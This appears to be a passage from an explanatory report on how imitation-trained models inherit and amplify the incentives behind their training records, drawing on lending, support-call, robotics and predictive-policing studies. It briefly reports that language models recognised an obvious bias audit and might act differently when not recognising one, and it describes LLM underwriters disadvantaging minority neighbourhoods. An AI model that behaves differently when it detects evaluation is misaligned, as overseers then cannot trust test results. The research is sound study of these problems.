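The simulation shows that the effects are large enough to appear with real characteristics and limited data. But the simulated officers followed the theory's decision rule exactly, so the simulation doesn't show that real officers behave that way. Its data also came from people the police had chosen to search, and it assumed the contraband findings were accurate.

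### Extending the theorems to volume pay

Rambachan and Roth study bias against a group, whereas volume pay lowers the standard for everyone. This can be inferred from their model, though it is not one of their results. Suppose a bonus is worth $v$ to the officer for each loan. The payoff becomes $Y - c - \tau R + v$, so the required chance of repayment falls by $v$ for all applicants.

In the four-type example, a bonus worth 10 percentage points lowers the unbiased officer's requirement from 70% to 60%. The officer now approves all applicants instead of three-quarters of them, and a copy learns to do the same, so the bonus affects the copy's decisions as much as the officer's.

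A model trained on repayment becomes stricter when the officer is paid by volume, even though the officer becomes more lenient. The salaried officer lends only to the best three types of applicant, so a model trained on those loans learns a repayment rate of 80%. The officer paid by volume lends to all four types, and the model learns a rate of 75%. If the bank requires 78%, the first model approves these files and the second refuses them. The second model is also more accurate, since 75% is the true rate. Its training data include applicants a careful officer would have turned away, though lending to them was expensive.

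The New England results suggest that even repayment, which looks like an objective outcome, can partly reflect the officers' incentives. Officers on volume pay made more loans and larger ones, and larger loans are harder to repay. A model trained on those loans without accounting for their size would attribute to the borrowers some defaults that the bonus had caused.

The timing of the data matters too. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a default model to loans from 2004, when every officer was on salary, and applied it to loans from 2005. It predicted defaults on loans from officers still on salary, but its predictions had no detectable relationship to defaults on loans from officers paid by volume. According to the theory, one reason is that a model trained on carefully screened borrowers will be too optimistic about people whom officers barely screened. Loan size is another, since the model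 still worked for loans no larger than the applicant had requested but failed for larger ones. A bank that switches from copying officers to predicting repayment will therefore still need to know how it was paying them when they made the loans.

### A lender with no officers to copy

Many online lenders already use models that predict default, with no loan officer involved. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. They had repayment records for 79,251 loans from 2019 and all the borrower data that the platform's risk model used.

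They tested whether loans to different groups earned the same return. If a lender judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, no group should be systematically more profitable than another. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, compared with 7.7% for Black borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform had therefore charged Black borrowers and men less than their risk implied. Its average target returns for both groups were among the highest, so it wasn't aiming to earn less from them.

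The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same facts. They traced the gaps to errors in the risk estimates, which were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors but break fair-lending law.

If biased officers had selected the training data, bias reversal would produce a model that is too generous to Black borrowers. A simpler explanation is that a model that can't use race or gender will misjudge groups whose risk differs in ways the remaining facts don't capture, even if nobody was biased. The audit is good evidence that a default model can err in a group's favour, but it can't show whether officers' earlier decisions contributed to the error, because it doesn't compare the model with officers.

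### Language models as mortgage underwriters

In other audits, researchers ask a general-purpose language model to act as an underwriter, the person who judges whether to lend and on what terms. The model draws on whatever its training text contained about borrowers and neighbourhoods, rather than copying a particular bank's officers or learning from that bank's repayment records.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five openly available models 197 simulated mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in the applicant's stated race. When the applications included income, credit score and other financial details, every model charged Black applicants more on average, by between 5 and 32 hundredths of a percentage point. Cook and Kazinnik compared these gaps with the 6.5 hundredths that Popick (2022) found in human lending after adjusting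 for similar details, and four of the five were larger.

The comparison can't show whether a model that copies officers amplifies the gap, because the models hadn't learned from the lenders in Popick's data. It also depends heavily on which human figure is used. Another study that Cook and Kazinnik cite found a gap of only about half a hundredth after adjusting for more factors. The models' results also depend on how much information they are given. When they were given only a credit score and the applicant's race, one of them charged Black applicants nearly a full percentage point less.

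Cook and Kazinnik suggest that the models may have absorbed prejudice from their training text, or learned statistical links between race and credit outcomes. They cite Fuster et al. (2022) and Bartlett et al. (2022) for the second possibility. They couldn't separate the two causes cleanly, but they believe prejudice played a substantial part. Neither explanation requires the model to have been trained on a loan officer's decisions.

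In a newer audit, *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared models with real lenders on individual mortgage applications. They started from applications that US lenders had refused in 2023 and made 8,373 pairs with identical finances, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population. One version in each pair came from a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other from a mostly white one with a similar relative income. Four small open models, set to give their most likely answer, decided each case and chose reasons for refusal from the nine that lenders use in official reports.

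Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of these applications, compared with 34.0% of the matched ones. The fourth model treated the two versions almost equally but gave more reasons when it refused the minority version.

The reasons the models gave suggest that they weren't imitating lenders. To measure overlap, Agarwal and colleagues divided the number of reasons a model and the lender shared by the number that either gave. The average was between 0.21 and 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models cited poor collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. Other research has found that real lenders cite poor collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white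 applicants.

The audit can't compare the models' approval gap with the lenders' because lenders had refused every application in the sample. The models had no credit scores to work with, so they may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would have with a full file. They were also much smaller than the systems a bank would probably buy.

Instructing the models to be fair had mixed effects. Telling one model to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, while asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

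Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no such gaps. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Their method could detect bias they had planted, so the result isn't just a failure to measure. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and might treat applicants differently when they don't recognise one. A name is also a different signal from a figure for a neighbourhood's minority population. Because the results are so sensitive to the design of the test, neither study reliably predicts how a model that imitates a bank's own loan officers would behave.

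### A student lender accused of copying its underwriters

The closest real case to a model copying a loan officer comes from a July 2025 settlement in which the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (*Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms, and describes how Earnest's underwriters and models worked together. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

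According to the document, Earnest's models recommended whether to lend and at what rate, but until 2018 its underwriters could in practice override them. The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Similar applicants sometimes got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

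Earnest began offering new student loans in 2019. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the company designed the model for these loans "in part or in whole, to replicate" its earlier decisions on refinancing. If so, the second theorem applies, and the model would have inherited whatever had shaped the underwriters' choices. Those choices were inconsistent, and a copy that takes the most likely action exaggerates a shared tendency most when the original choices are inconsistent.

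Nobody has published the measurements that would show whether this happened. The state alleges that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups, but does not say how the company paid its underwriters. None of the other audits compares a model with the loan officers it learned from.

The records of the New England trial could be used to make the comparison described earlier, between a model that copies officers who had the bonus and one that copies officers who didn't. The bonus raised the officers' approval rate by about 8 percentage points, so a larger gap between the two models' approval rates on the same new applications would be amplification. The models would also have to set loan amounts, because the bonus raised those too.

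## Hidden causes and growing errors in behavioural cloning

The New England officers on volume pay could earn their bonus all year, so a model trained to imitate them would have learned from one steady incentive. Other incentives vary over time. Suppose a bank pays its loan officers a bonus every four weeks. They approve 50% of borderline files in each of the first three weeks and 80% in the fourth, when the bonus is due. The files look alike from week to week and the record doesn't include the date, so a model trained on all four weeks learns the average approval rate, 57.5%.

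| Files approved, out of 100 a week | Each of weeks 1 to 3 | Week 4 | Four-week total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without a bonus | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Officers with the bonus | 50 | 80 | 230 |
| Copy that samples | 57.5 | 57.5 | 230 |
| Copy that takes the likeliest action | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The sampling copy matches the officers' total, so an auditor who checked only totals would report that the copy had simply inherited the incentive. But the incentive now affects decisions in weeks when no bonus is due. In the second week the copy approves 7.5 more files than the officers did, and in the fourth it approves 22.5 fewer. If the bank abolishes the bonus, the officers go back to approving 50 files a week, while the copy continues to approve 57.5 until someone retrains it. Adding the date to the record would restore the officers' timing, including the extra approvals before a bonus, even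 though the copy can't earn one.

### Causes that are missing from the record

An unobserved confounder is a cause missing from the data that affects both the expert's action and something else that matters, such as another recorded fact or the outcome. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, point out that imitation learning usually assumes that the copy can observe everything the expert observed, and therefore that there are no unobserved confounders.

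In one example, an ant-like robot has to cross a maze in a wind that nobody records. The expert knows which way the robot's body faces, but the model trained to copy the expert has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. During the demonstrations, the compass tends to point east when the expert turns right, because eastward gusts cause both. The model learns to turn right whenever the compass points east, so it steers into walls when the wind changes.

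In simulations of such tasks, copies that used every recorded fact almost never reached the goal. Tagor and colleagues then used a causal diagram to decide which facts a copy could safely rely on, and left out the compass. A behavioural clone with this restriction reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one. With a humanoid robot, on a task of more than 1,000 steps, it reached only 30.8%. Two methods that added practice in the maze and drew on techniques for inferring an expert's goals averaged about 90%.

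*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a complete test, based on the same kind of diagram, of whether cloning can match an expert's performance despite hidden causes. The diagram is hard for a company to draw if it doesn't know which incentives shaped its records.

A copy can sometimes infer a hidden cause from earlier steps. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends this for causes that the expert could observe, as the officers could observe the date. For instance, a run of approvals suggests that it is the fourth week. Once the copy is in use, however, the earlier approvals are its own. If it samples each decision based on its previous ones that week, a chance run of approvals will lead it to infer that a bonus is due and to keep approving about 80% of files. Sampling this way reproduces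 the officers' mix of weeks, so this would happen in about one week in four, but at random times.

### Relying on a symptom

The compass misleads because it accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed how easily copies come to rely on such clues. It describes a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking from the light without detecting pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake. An identical model trained with the dashboard covered drives well, although it has less information.

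To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated control tasks and video games. The copies still predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When they performed the tasks on their own, they either needed many more demonstrations to match copies without the extra input or never matched them. In Pong, the copy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better than the copy without it, but played worse.

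De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from driving. In an experiment by Wang and others, a model given the car's recent path predicted demonstrations better than a model without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes one common failure, the copycat problem, in which a model that receives the recent past learns to repeat the previous action. In the related inertia problem, a driving model learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews these cases and concludes that each has so far needed either its own fix or expensive further consultation with the expert. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some blame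 the difference between the situations in the data and those the model creates by acting.

Causal confusion can strengthen an incentive's effect. Suppose the bank's officers skip the notes field when they are rushing for the bonus, leaving it blank on 90% of files in the fourth week and 10% in other weeks. Within any week, blank notes are unrelated to the decision. Over the whole period, though, the officers approve 72.5% of files with blank notes and about 51% of the rest. If software then replaces the officers and nobody writes notes, a sampling copy approves 72.5% of all files, compared with the officers' average of 57.5%.

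If the software filled in the field automatically, the same copy would approve about 51%, and the bonus would have almost no effect. The incentive is equally strong in both cases, but the clue changes differently once the copy is in use.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Each reply in a support call affects what the customer says next, whereas the decision about one applicant doesn't change the next applicant's file. A small mistake on a call can therefore lead the model into a situation that no worker faced, where the recordings offer little guidance and further mistakes are likely. Researchers call this build-up of mistakes compounding error.

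Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose a copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, measured in situations the expert encountered. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

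$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as 100, the maximum total cost for 100 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be $\varepsilon T$, or 1. The table also includes an intermediate case, a copy that gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

| Steps in the task | Each mistake affects one step | Copy never recovers from its first mistake | Upper limit, $\varepsilon T^2$ |
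|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Ross and colleagues note that in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. It grows only in proportion to the length if mistakes are easy to recover from and the copy's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself. The extra cost is then at most $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a wrong action never adds more than five steps' worth of cost, the extra cost in the 100-step task is at most 5.

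DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") trains the copy on the situations it reaches. The copy first learns from the expert's recordings and then performs the task. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation that came up. The copy trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

In a kart-racing game, recording more laps by a human driver didn't improve an ordinary clone, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. A clone trained with DAgger never fell off the track after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data contained no examples of getting free until DAgger added them.

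DAgger corrects the copy's departures from the expert but not the expert's habits. If a support agent whose calls are timed labels the new situations, the copy may receive more examples of ending calls early. The timer might matter less to an agent labelling old calls with no customer waiting, but the experiments didn't test this, because neither expert worked under such an incentive.

### When the length of the task doesn't matter

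The quadratic limit starts from the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead considered the chance that a copy departs from the expert at least once during the task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the copy and the expert pass through identical situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The extra cost is at most that chance multiplied by the largest possible total cost.

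For an ordinary behavioural clone, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{extra cost} \leq \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total cost, $n$ is the number of recordings and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models that training chooses among. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the limit grows in proportion to the length rather than its square. This requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that the set of candidates doesn't grow with the task.

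In the experiments, copies of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari game player did about as well, relative to the expert, on long tasks as on short ones. Copies that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, apparently because those sequences require a more complex model.

The result is reassuring about long tasks, but office records may not meet its conditions. Workers are inconsistent, and when the expert is inconsistent, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the expert, but a model that isn't given the date can't match officers whose decisions depend on it.

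Actions that vary continuously cause another difficulty, because a copy can match a choice between two buttons exactly but can only come close to a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed tasks where this matters a great deal. A copy that chooses each action smoothly from the current state alone makes errors in use that are at least proportional to

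$$1.05^T \varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling. Here $\varepsilon_n$ describes how small an error training can achieve on the expert's own situations with $n$ recordings. Over 100 steps the first factor is about 131. This can happen even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. The recordings fit two different accounts of how the system responds, and a correction that steadies the system under one account destabilises it under the other.

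Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways around the problem. Ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In their simulations, generating actions with a diffusion model also helped, and committing to several actions at a time helped further. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and errors did not grow this way for the walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues, even though its actions were continuous. The results on discrete choices apply more closely to copies that approve loans or write replies.

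### Patterns in human demonstrations

Theories of imitation often treat people's mistakes as random. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Demonstration Sidetracks* with 40 people recruited as they passed through a university building. After up to three minutes of practice, each person had one attempt at using a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. Thirty-three succeeded.

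The researchers replayed the attempts in a simulator and marked four kinds of "sidetrack": exploring the controls, making a mistake, moving back and forth to line up with a target, and pausing. Sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time. They were moderately more common around transitions between parts of the task. Windows around these transitions covered 40% of the time but contained 54.7% of the sidetracks. Lining-up movements also clustered near the jars and the cup, partly because of how the researchers defined them.

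The effect of the controller is more relevant to incentives. When the arm was moving, people used a single button or joystick 75% of the time, although combining movements would often have been quicker. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of controlling several movements at once. The controller thus pushed people towards a shared habit, as a timer does with support agents, and a copy could learn to move the arm one direction at a time even though it has no controller to struggle with. The participants were novices doing one short task, so the 48% figure probably doesn't apply to experienced staff.

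Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, examined why models trained to imitate human behaviour often act strangely. They wrote programs that control a simulated robot in ways that resemble human demonstrations. The robot's movements follow narrow paths, vary in strategy and depend on earlier plans as well as the current situation. Because the programs can produce unlimited data, the researchers could rule out a shortage of examples as the cause.

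Copies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, while copies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Compounding error and the demonstrating program's hidden plans both seem to contribute to this gap. Choosing more often gives a copy more chances to go wrong, but copies that chose at every step from a randomly delayed view of the situation also did well, so compounding error does not seem to explain the whole gap. When the demonstrating program had to draw up a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close.

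A worker's plan is also a hidden cause. Someone who has decided to clear the queue before lunch may handle several calls quickly, and no single screenshot shows that decision. A longer history may reveal the plan, but in Park and Levine's tests, adding history improved the copies' predictions and could worsen their performance, even with unlimited data. They couldn't determine whether causal confusion or the greater variety of possible inputs was responsible. The demonstrations were scripted, and most results average only two training runs.

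### When drift becomes amplification

A copy can drift a long way from the workers' behaviour without strengthening any particular tendency. Suppose a support call has 100 steps, and on each one the copy is a second quicker or a second slower than an agent would be. If both are equally likely and the steps are independent, a call is typically about 10 seconds too long or too short, but the average length doesn't change. If the copy is quicker on 60 of the steps, the average call is 20 seconds shorter, and the drift amplifies the effect of the agents' timer only in this second case.

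A copy's errors can mostly be of one kind because of a clue such as the blank notes field, or because the copy overextends a habit the workers shared. This can also happen because the task makes some errors harder to undo than others. If a difficult call needs 30 steps and the copy wrongly hangs up with a probability of 1% at each step, it will cut off 26% of such calls. Staying on the line for one step too many adds a few seconds to a call and does nothing for the customers who were cut off. The Mario clone had a similar problem, since any error that left it against an obstacle was hard to undo.

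The evidence on compounding errors comes mainly from robots and games, where nobody was working for a bonus. It shows how copying can strengthen a habit, but not how often this happens to habits created by pay. The usual test counts how often the model disagrees with workers on recorded cases. It would miss this growth because it leaves out situations that only the model reaches. A company would learn more by showing human agents part of the model's own calls, asking when they would hang up, and checking whether the model hung up sooner or later. The result also matters for the next model if the company trains it on those calls.

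## Policing: records shaped by targets and fed back into patrols

Police software has created feedback loops, in which a model's actions produce the data it is next trained on. The software predicts where crime will occur, commanders send patrols there, and the crimes the patrols find enter the records used for the next prediction. A company would create a similar loop if it trained its next support model on calls that the current model handled. A tendency that the model at first only inherited could become stronger with each round.

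This kind of software predicts police records rather than directly copying an officer's decisions, so it isn't a behavioural clone. But officers with targets to meet produce many of those records.

### Targets in New York

In 1994 the New York City Police Department introduced Compstat, a system in which senior officials question local commanders about their crime figures at regular meetings. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, surveyed retired officers about the years before and after Compstat began. They asked whether the officers personally knew of crime reports altered to make the numbers look better, and asked them to rate how much pressure managers had put on precinct staff, from 1 (least) to 10 (most). "Index crimes" are the serious offences that make up the headline figures.

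| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

One officer described a robbery that was recorded as two lesser offences, a larceny and an assault. Hospital figures are also consistent with police under-recording crime. Emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while police reported a substantial decline.

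The survey's sample wasn't random. The 1,770 officers in the analysis came from a voluntary register of retirees, and about half of those invited replied. Their "personal knowledge" could also include things they had heard from others. A police spokesman complained to HuffPost (2012) that an earlier report by Eterno and Silverman didn't explain how they had chosen the sample, but the 2014 article does.

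Managers wanted fewer serious crimes on record but more stops. Recorded stops rose from roughly 97,000 in 2002 to 686,000 in 2011, although reported crime was falling. Lawyers presented answers from the same survey in court. Of the officers who had retired by 1994, 9% recalled high pressure to increase stops, compared with 35% of those who had retired after 2002. In a 2012 evaluation, a supervisor called an officer effective for making one arrest and 20 stops in target areas.

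These answers were evidence in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over the stops. After a nine-week trial, a judge ruled in August 2013 that the city had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights, according to the Second Circuit appeals court. The court-appointed NYPD Monitor (2022) quotes her finding that the department's "performance goals" had "created pressure to carry out stops". The city suggested that officers might have been documenting more of their stops, but offered no evidence. The size of the incentive effect is unknown because there was no comparison group of officers without targets.

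All of this evidence comes from one police force. Eterno and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which 79% of 166 responding US agencies used Compstat, but that doesn't show that managers at those agencies applied the same pressure.

### Crime and where police looked

Police usually record a burglary because the victim reports it, but they usually record a drug sale because an officer was nearby and chose to act. The number of drug arrests in an area therefore depends on how many patrols it gets and how hard officers look, as well as on how many people there use drugs. New York's stop records, which Rambachan and Roth used in their simulation, are an extreme case. Only about 12% of stops led to an arrest or a summons.

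An incentive distorts a map of crime when it acts more strongly in some places than in others, for example because officers can meet an arrest target more easily in a neighbourhood they already patrol heavily. If every precinct instead downgraded a tenth of its robberies, each precinct's share of the city's recorded robberies would stay the same, and so would the patrols that software assigned based on those shares.

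*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested what happens when software learns from police records. Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

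They then gave Oakland's drug-crime records to an algorithm that PredPol, a large supplier of police software, had published. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. The predicted rate of crime in area $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the area's usual rate and each earlier crime, at time $t_i$, adds a boost that fades with time. The size of the boost depends on $\theta$ and the speed at which it fades on $\omega$. The formula has no term for how many officers were there to record the crimes.

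For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the squares of the city with the highest predicted rates. Policing those squares would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This shows that the model inherited a skew, but not whether it amplified it, because Lum and Isaac didn't calculate the same ratio for the patrols that Oakland's commanders had chosen.

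Lum and Isaac's second simulation added a feedback loop. They reasoned that officers with an incentive to appear productive might look for extra arrests wherever they were sent, so they added 20% to the crimes observed in each flagged square and fed the total back into the algorithm. Over the year, the algorithm predicted a widening gap between flagged squares and the rest, compared with a run without the extra crimes. The direction of this effect is informative, but the 20% is an assumption. The increase is also a percentage of crimes already in the data, which limits how far a square's record can grow.

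PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests, but Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction hardly matters for drug offences, since there is rarely a victim to call the police. The study is therefore best read as a test of what the algorithm does with records shaped by police activity.

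### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model in which one officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn contains one red ball for each recorded crime in district A and one black ball for each in district B.

1. Each morning, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
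2. The officer finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in district A or $\lambda_B$ in district B.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of that district's colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

Suppose the districts have equal crime but, because of past targets, A has six records and B has four. The table shows one possible run, leaving out days when the officer finds nothing.

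| Crime found in | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| A | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| A | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| A | 9 | 5 | 64% |

In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts, here Beta(6, 4), which has an average of 60%. B ends up with more than half the patrols in about a quarter of runs, and A ends up with more than 75% in about a sixth. With starting counts of 600 and 400, A's share would settle within about three points of 60% in 95% of runs.

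So when crime is equal, the loop on average preserves the original skew indefinitely without strengthening it, and more patrolling never reveals that the right share is 50%. A would still get the extra patrols even if its extra records came from an arrest target that the department abolished years ago.

The result changes when the crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues proved that if the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to B, whatever the starting records. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send slightly more than half to B. In the model, patrols find crime slightly more often in B, so more patrols go there and find still more crime.

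With rates this close, however, no police force would reach the end state that the theorem establishes. Ignoring chance, B's records grow in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1. If each started with 100 records, B would receive three-quarters of the patrols only after about 24 million discoveries.

The process is faster when the rates differ more and the system discards old data, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, starting from 609 and 379 records. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use to set the daily rates at 3.69 and 2.82 crimes, and they removed each ball with a 1% probability after every round. In proportion to these rates, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100%.

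Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols. That is an error of three percentage points, compared with 43 when only discoveries count.

### Discounting crimes found by frequent patrols

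Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. After each discovery, draw a second ball, and add the new record only if the ball is the other district's colour. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of records and $n$ is their total, the chances of adding a record for A and for B on a given day are

$$\frac{n_A}{n}\,\lambda_A\,\frac{n_B}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n_B}{n}\,\lambda_B\,\frac{n_A}{n}$$

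The patrol shares are the same in both expressions, so they cancel out, and records accumulate in proportion to $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$.

Suppose A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols, B receives the other 100, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, leaving nine from each.

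A department could filter its data this way without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues applied the filter in simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. Without the filter, they varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the correct shares.

The correction accounts for how often officers visit a district, but not for how an incentive changes what they do there. If an arrest target led officers to record twice as many offences per visit in A as in B, even though both had equal crime, the corrected urn would send two-thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports both track true crime, and they warn that the correction may fail if they don't.

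### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

The best field evidence comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map marked with 20 boxes, 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days.

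The table covers arrests of Black, Latino and white people. The North Hollywood counts adjust for its smaller number of algorithm days.

| Division | Black and Latino share of arrests, analyst days | Same share, algorithm days | Arrests inside boxes, analyst days | Arrests inside boxes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
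| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

The algorithm did not significantly change the ethnic mix of arrests. It roughly doubled arrests inside the boxes, but its boxes also contained more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were similar or lower. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly.

Few studies compare a model with the people who would otherwise do the same job, and this one did so with random assignment. For arrests across whole divisions, it is good evidence against a large immediate change. There were few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also be real. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had a stake in the result as co-founders and directors of PredPol, according to the published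 version's disclosure.

The trial provides much less evidence about long-run loops. It lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, and the two kinds of day alternated in the same streets. Crimes recorded on algorithm days presumably entered the same database as the rest, so a skew that built up over time could have affected the analyst's maps too, and comparing the two kinds of day would then not reveal it. A test of the loop would need to keep some divisions on one method for years and compare them with others.

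The algorithm also learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, the kind of data for which the urn model predicts a weak feedback loop. Patrols might even reverse this loop, because if they deter burglars, fewer victims call the police and the next prediction falls. At the average level of patrolling, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the two differed. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

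Some current systems use personal information. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page described a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of these stops were used to train later predictions, the feedback loop would steer police toward particular people instead of particular places, but the reporting doesn't establish that this happens. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover software that only ranks places.

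### When retraining keeps a bias within bounds

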